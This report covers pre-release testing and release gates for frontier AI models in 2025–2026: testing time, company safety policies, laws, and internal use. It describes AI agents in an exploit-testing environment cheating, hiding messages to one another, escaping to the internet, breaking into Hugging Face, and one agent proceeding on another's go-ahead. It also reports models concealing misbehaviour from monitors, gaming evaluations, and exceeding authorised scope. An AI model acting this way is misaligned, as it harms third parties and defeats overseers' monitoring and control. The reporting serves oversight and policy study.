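The European Union's AI Act regulates makers of general-purpose models. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code to help them comply, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls a minimum of 20 business days for testing "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as quoted by miclchen. Systemic risks are dangers on a very large scale, such as help with biological weapons.

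Nine of the models in the table came out after the code. The median documented time for these was 10 weekdays, half the code's figure of 20, which none of them reached. GPT-5 came closest. METR received it exactly four weeks before release, which would be 20 weekdays if access lasted until release, but METR describes its evaluation as taking three weeks.

These shortfalls do not prove that any company broke the code. The quoted sentence does not refer specifically to outside testers, and a company's own staff may have tested for much longer. "Appropriate for most" also allows exceptions. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio aims to follow, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". An upgrade of a familiar model might need less time.

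According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must have independent evaluators test their models unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Giving every model 20 business days would also strain the testers. Between 9 June and 17 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A team testing one model at a time would need 140 business days for these seven. Even if it had started four weeks before the first release, it would have had only 135 weekdays by the last one, before subtracting holidays and any time spent on other developers' models.

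The releases were also close together. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. A team large enough to spend 20 days on each model would have had much less to do in July. Longer access would therefore help only if testers also had more staff or developers spread out their releases.

### What testers complain about

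In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups get for testing from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the shorter periods reckless, arguing that more powerful models call for more caution.

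The figures for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 support the complaint that testers get only days. GPT-4 is a demanding comparison, though, because OpenAI was then releasing major models much less often and a long delay held up fewer of them. A few months after the report, OpenAI gave METR about three weeks with GPT-5, so the shortest periods did not become a general rule.

City AM also cites researchers who said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Access times can't confirm or refute this complaint, because it is about how thorough the tests were. For GPT-6.2 Astra, at least, OpenAI gave SecureBio a version without biological safeguards so that SecureBio could measure the model's full ability in this area.

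By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days instead of weeks to evaluate a model. Researchers also often shared a single connection with other testers, so they quickly reached its usage limit and could not finish large evaluations before release. A company could therefore report ten days of access even if each tester got far less use of the model. Results took longer to interpret too, because models were cheating more and increasingly recognising when they were being tested.

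Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary. A tester that wants access to the next model has to stay on good terms with the company that makes it. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 shows how little a tester can do if a company refuses access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of concern about that decision inside the institute and the British government. AISI could still test the model later, but too late to influence the safeguards at launch.

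Developers can also limit what outside testers tell the public. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What the companies answer

OpenAI responded to the 2025 report by pointing to automated tools and tests on nearly final models, according to City AM. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the same report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks.

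Automation saves time because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and testers can reuse those questions on the next model. It helps less with an unfamiliar danger, because someone first has to think of a test for it. Automated results can also be misleading, as METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been if nobody had checked for cheating.

A company can also start testing earlier. Outside experts saw versions of GPT-4o from several stages of its training, and METR examined Mythos 5.2 weeks before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, favours outside testing during training because a model with harmful aims could do damage inside the company before the public uses it. OpenAI says that its own staff can now use GPT-6 Astra and similar models only after the models pass an alignment evaluation, which tests for behaviour the developers did not intend.

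Early testing leaves more time to fix problems, but the results may not apply to the finished model. The best use of a long testing period is probably to look for problems in an early version and reserve some days for the final one. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra followed this pattern, and the launch candidates arrived 11 days before the release.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes assessments of a company's internal incidents, monitoring and use of AI in research. METR ran such assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. They give testers months instead of days, but each new model still needs its own check because a company may release several models before the next assessment.

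The "similarly safe" exemption in the European code is based on the argument that a small change to a model needs only a small amount of new testing. This is sensible if the change is small, because a tester who spent 20 days on one model could concentrate on what differs in the next.

It is hard to know in advance what a new release has changed, and similar ability scores are weak evidence that its safeguards still work. SecureBio found no clear jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, and the model scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on some tests. A company might have treated it as a minor update on that basis. But with the filters off, its rate of refusing to help evade DNA checks had fallen from 100% to about 2%.

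Small gains between releases can also add up. In one of Anthropic's own tests, biologists and other experts worked with a model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the results would have taken 8.4 working days without the model for Opus 5.5, and 15 for Mythos 5.2, which came out seven weeks later. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, calls the overall improvement modest and agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross its next threshold for biological risk. But Mowshowitz doubts that comparing each model with the previous one will reveal a dangerous step in advance.

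### Whether short testing has hidden a known problem

No case described here shows outside testers missing a dangerous flaw because they ran out of time. The problem that came closest to a public release was GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to refuse, which SecureBio found within four days. It would have been a weakness in the second line of defence, since every version with the full safeguards refused the requests throughout. But attackers can sometimes trick the filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

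The other cases are gaps in knowledge rather than known failures. Nobody has shown what Apollo would have found in Opus 4.6 with another month. AISI could not check OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5, which left open whether it worked. OpenAI did release a GPT-4o update with a serious flaw, sycophancy, but none of the required checks measured it, so more days of the same tests might have changed nothing.

This absence of evidence is not very reassuring. To show that testers missed a flaw because they were rushed, someone would have to discover the flaw after release, establish that the tested version already had it, and show that the testers would have found it using the same methods with more time. Confidentiality agreements make the last two steps hard for outsiders. A criminal who found such a flaw would also have no reason to report it.

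More time with existing tests can't reveal everything. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved this test with their safeguards turned off. AISI published the result on 1 December, three months after the system card for GPT-6 Astra, though it may have told OpenAI earlier. A tester who had only older, easier exercises in September could have run them for 20 days without learning whether the model could solve the new test.

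Some questions require access to the company as well as the model. OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour, which METR took as a sign that the monitoring worked. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would want to know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't answer this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

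Testers could measure how much extra days help by continuing after release with the same methods and recording when they found each problem. Short access would matter less than critics fear if nearly all the serious findings came in the first week, as SecureBio's main one did. But if many came in the third or fourth week, a tester with three days would miss most of them.

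## Who can hold back a frontier model

Outside testers can warn a company about a model, but they normally can't stop its release. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found that the model had stopped refusing some dangerous requests. If OpenAI had ignored the finding, SecureBio could only have complained. Several checks can partly restrict the release of a frontier model, but most leave the decision with the company that wants to launch it.

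### What the companies promise

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a release. In a typical policy, the company names some dangerous abilities, tests each model for them, and promises extra protections if a model has them.

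OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can overrule its decision.

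OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no firm standard for how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. Version 3.0 applies them to misuse, AI research and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend). An internal body must accept the company's safety argument before general release.

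Anthropic has changed its promises the most. It once promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

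Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. The chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report in only two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for it. The second is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models, so the second situation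 may soon be common.

The reviewers get the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic would like them to finish before the board's review but does not yet require it. Under the policy, Anthropic does not have to wait until the 30 days are over to release a model. The reviewers have some independence because the trust must approve them, they can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism if they leave out confidential details.

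In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that its own staff had also missed a deadline, finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The company then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked.

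### When a rival releases first

All three companies have allowed for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

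That last condition sets a low minimum if the rival is very careless. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI required 90 while a rival released a similar model at 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet the condition. The condition on overall risk is the stronger protection, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic's policy lets the company justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose much of the danger, which is called a "marginal risk" argument. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report. Some of Anthropic's promises also depend on its competitors.

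| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
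| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover the situation critics worry about most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to. Google DeepMind likewise warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it used some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

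Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. It admits that this has not happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new policy, adds that Anthropic was always free to revise its promises and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research centre GovAI, says that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company would break. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

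Both points are reasonable, but in practice they make the companies' promises weakest when competition is most intense, which is also when reviewers are most likely to be short of time.

### Releases that someone did hold back

In 2026, the US government issued a directive restricting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted it. The same year, it made a request rather than issuing a directive for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI began with a preview for trusted partners. These cases show that a government can hold back a model without a permanent licensing system. But when it intervenes case by case, companies can't tell which models it will restrict next or what evidence will satisfy it.

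OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra under its own framework. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and experts' assessments.

OpenAI released the model about four weeks later. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, The Next Web (2026) reported. The released version refuses to write code that demonstrates how to exploit a security flaw, and separate safety systems can stop work that looks like an attack. Business customers can't use it until an administrator turns it on. According to the model's system card, OpenAI also retested it against tricks that had defeated its safeguards in earlier testing, and ran new automated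 attacks to look for others.

The model therefore reached the public despite being rated at the highest danger level. That rating required OpenAI to add protections. The four weeks ended when OpenAI decided that these were good enough, and nobody outside the company had to agree. A security company that wants to find flaws before criminals do would still welcome the release, and OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses less.

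On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The concerns were about whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Such faults are especially serious in a model that can use people's files and accounts.

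Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never tried to go beyond its authorised scope in testing. Either GPT-6.1 behaved worse than its predecessor or OpenAI tested it harder. Either way, the earlier model's good results would have been a poor reason to skip tests on the later one.

Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of interacting AI agents, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli noted that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued that these choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

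OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, and SecureBio spent part of that time testing the model. Barez had warned that training a model to pass the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failure. To show that it had removed the cause, OpenAI would need good results on tests it had not used to correct the model.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay at an earlier stage. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), presents the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws that the essay proposes. The six weeks apply to training, although some headlines described the delay as a pause in releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) does report a pause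 in the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, lists what Anthropic is doing with the time:

- finding and fixing security flaws;
- building restricted computer clusters for sensitive models;
- cleaning the data and exercises it uses in training;
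- replacing outside software with its own.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Many things can move a share price in one day, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

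These cases weaken the claim that companies never hold anything back under commercial pressure. They are less useful for judging how often companies released a model they should have held back, because a company has no reason to announce a delay it considered and rejected.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but not to get the European Commission's approval before release. The Commission can ask for information, impose fines, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began in August 2026.

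Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice make a firmer promise. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, as METR notes. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Before release, they must also send a report to the Commission's AI Office. If that report is not ready, a company acting in good faith can submit an interim version, release the model, and send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still judge the risks acceptable before release.

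California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and of the role outside evaluators played. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but no official has to approve the model. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

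California requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The effect depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A company could therefore break one of its more ambitious promises and still comply with the law.

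Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.) The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

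So the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who starts early can learn how a company works, but at first may have only the company's own rules to check it against. Audits of internal controls could still help by revealing that a company routinely releases models before its safety staff finish reviewing them. The auditor could report this but may not be able to stop the next launch.

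A disputed draft bill would let the government block a frontier model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the text on 16 October, after Anthropic had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

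The court test would make it hard to act on an unfinished review. If testers have completed half their work and found nothing conclusive, the government can't show that a catastrophe is likely, let alone imminent, so the company can release the model. The test is a list of prohibitions in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because it allows any model that nobody has proved dangerous. But it would also protect companies from officials who block a model out of excessive caution or political hostility.

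In his November essay, Amodei proposes letting government agencies block the training or release of a model that reaches certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency would need to show that protections were missing, which is much easier than showing that disaster was close. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

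| Gate | Who decides | Main evidence | If the review is unfinished on launch day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | The company's Risk Report and comments on it | The model need not wait for outside reviewers |
| OpenAI's framework | The company's leadership | The company's tests of abilities and safeguards | A High or Critical model waits until the leadership is satisfied |
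| European Code | The company, though the Commission can intervene later | The company's risk assessment | The company must already have judged the risks acceptable, but the full report can follow within 15 business days |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Its framework and risk assessment | It must publish a summary by release, but needs no approval |
| White House accord | The company | Outside audits and internal controls | The announced deadlines are not tied to any release |
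| Draft bill | A court, if the government asks | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | The release goes ahead |

### Should there be a firm gate?

Supporters of a firm gate can point to the last column of the table, where none of the six gates makes a model wait for an outsider's approval. OpenAI's framework and the European Code both make a dangerous model wait, but only until the company that built it judges the risk acceptable. An independent gatekeeper would not lose sales by holding back a model. It could apply the same rule to every company, which would remove much of the pressure behind the clauses about rivals.

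One objection is that a gate delays useful models. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth *B* a day and a review delays it by *d* days. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *q* the chance that the review finds it, and *H* the harm that finding it would prevent. The delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *B* × *d*.

In an invented example, a 20-day delay at $10 million a day costs $200 million. If the model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and the delay gives a 50% chance of finding it, the delay is worth the money when the flaw would do more than $40 billion of damage. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as its benchmark for novel biological weapons, would far exceed that threshold, while lesser flaws, such as an irritating personality, would fall short of it. This favours delaying releases to check only for the most severe dangers and leaving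 lesser ones to gradual release.

The quality of the review matters as much as the length of the delay. If hurried reviewers have only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the harm would have to exceed $400 billion to justify the delay. A gate with too few reviewers could therefore impose the whole cost of waiting and provide little of the benefit. A government would need enough testers before it set up a gate. One team spending 20 business days on each model could not have kept up with releases from Anthropic and OpenAI alone in the second half of 2026.

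A gate could also favour large firms. A $5 million review would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 25% for one with revenue of $20 million. California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's policy likewise recommends sparing smaller developers. But an exemption based on revenue alone would be risky if a small company built a very dangerous model. A threshold based on what the model can do would be safer, but someone would have to test small companies' models to see which ones meet it.

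Large companies can also shape the rules to suit themselves. Barez warned of this in September, before it became public that Anthropic had been circulating a bill to regulate its own industry.

The hardest objection to a US gate is foreign competition. The gate would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, and Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Much depends on how long the gate takes. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one company had to undergo a four-week review, it would lose a good part of such a lead. If all US companies had to, their order would change little, and the relevant comparison would be with the best foreign developers.

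A gate also needs a rule for what happens if the review isn't finished by the deadline. If the model is released automatically after 20 days, a company could answer reviewers' questions slowly until the deadline passes. If the model stays blocked until the reviewers finish, they could delay it for months without having to justify a refusal. As a compromise, reviewers could be allowed to extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with published reasons, and to stop the clock while they wait for the company to answer.

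## AI systems used inside companies before release

By the time a model reaches a review for public release, its developer has already trained it, tested it and often given it to staff for their own work (internal use). The review comes too late to prevent any damage the model does during those stages. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a release review would not have covered it.

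### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent got into some of the company's internal systems over a weekend in July. Hugging Face announced this on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said a combination of its own models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

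OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which models must find and exploit software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, it turned off safeguards that limit such work in its public products. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, and most agents were supposed to work alone. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert on 27 June.

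| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and the security team began repairs that also deleted the messages |
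| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents rebuilt their message board and got back onto the internet |
| 9–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster, and a new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected passwords for other systems. They also used four accounts on other services without permission. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The attack ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

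*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* counts about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover. At ten seconds each, a person would need 49 hours to read them. Hugging Face instead used AI to analyse its logs in hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

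The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answers, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

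Some agents declined to take part. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and paused, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. Testing one agent alone could have missed this, because the agent's first judgement was sound.

### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which uses AI to read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system did not cover the test. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the version it had in early July might have done worse.

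OpenAI also had warnings that did not depend on that system. One of its teams had seen the messages and the internet access more than six weeks before agents got into Hugging Face, and the June alert came two weeks before they did. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. More reviewers might not have helped if they had no clear way to report what they saw or stop the test.

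OpenAI has since changed its rules. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued. OpenAI also now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It disabled the prototype, paused part of the training of its newest models, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August.

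The problem occurred in more than one test and at more than one company. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, which also lacked the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training a second time.

### Should outsiders test during training?

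The break-in fits Marius Hobbhahn's argument for outside testing during training. In a post quoted by Axios, Hobbhahn wrote that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, outside testers who see only a nearly finished model start testing after the first dangerous period.

OpenAI's investigation found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. By comparing versions from the start and end of that run, testers might have noticed the increase early enough to correct it.

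Earlier testing also has risks, though, because the breach happened during a test. Testers would need a secure environment and monitoring before they tried to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that both help but that it is hard to build a box that can hold something much smarter than its builders. Training also keeps changing the model, so testers would have to repeat their work on several versions, and some already get only days with one. They would also need the authority to stop a run, or their report could have as little effect as the warnings in May and June.

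A reassuring test of the finished product would reveal little about how the same model behaves without the product's instructions and software. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use models internally. OpenAI built an evaluation after the incident and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

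### How much of the research Claude does

The more of a company's research its models do, the more unreleased work there is to review. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a colleague could once read an engineer's daily output in an hour, reading it as carefully today would take 45 hours. (The hour is invented.)

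These figures measure who writes the code and how much of it there is. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all that without understanding the work. Anthropic's own models produce the ratings behind the estimate, so a model that overrates its contribution would raise the figure.

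People still approve the work, but software does much of the checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny places Anthropic at a stage where AI reviews changes automatically and people step in only for exceptions. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

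### METR's estimate and its missing evidence

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they conducted about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared the recent rate of progress on well-specified tasks with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

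| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Calculation that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up in progress. If the contributions add together, progress would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and 2 times with it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

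Faster progress on benchmarks affects how often reviewers need to assess models. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast, the six months that can pass between its Risk Reports contain as much progress as a year did before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' labour *L* and the computing power for their experiments *C* contribute equally to research output:

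*output* = *L*^½ × *C*^½.

If *C* stays the same, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra thinks better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast as before, because they are only one source of progress and growth in computing power has not sped up. That implies four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

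Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and giving labour and computing power equal weight is a convenient assumption rather than a measurement. But Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar speed-up, about twelvefold. If researchers get ten times as much done, people who read at their old speed can't check all of it as thoroughly.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding details that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern because the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms.

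The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure seemed plausible. Two was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so readers needed to know about this uncertainty, which the public version left out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

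### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company credited that score to more computing power and investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

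AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only one shows a clear acceleration, so the share of code that AI writes is poor evidence of how fast research is moving. The 88% figure is more useful for judging oversight, although a person can steer a change without reading the finished code.

A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become more useful since the data for the October report were collected, or it may help in ways that the index did not detect.

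### Asking staff to explain their work

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, test whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. Auditors examine a "contribution", such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution can include the work of hundreds of AI agents, and whoever directed them and accepted the result is accountable for all of it.

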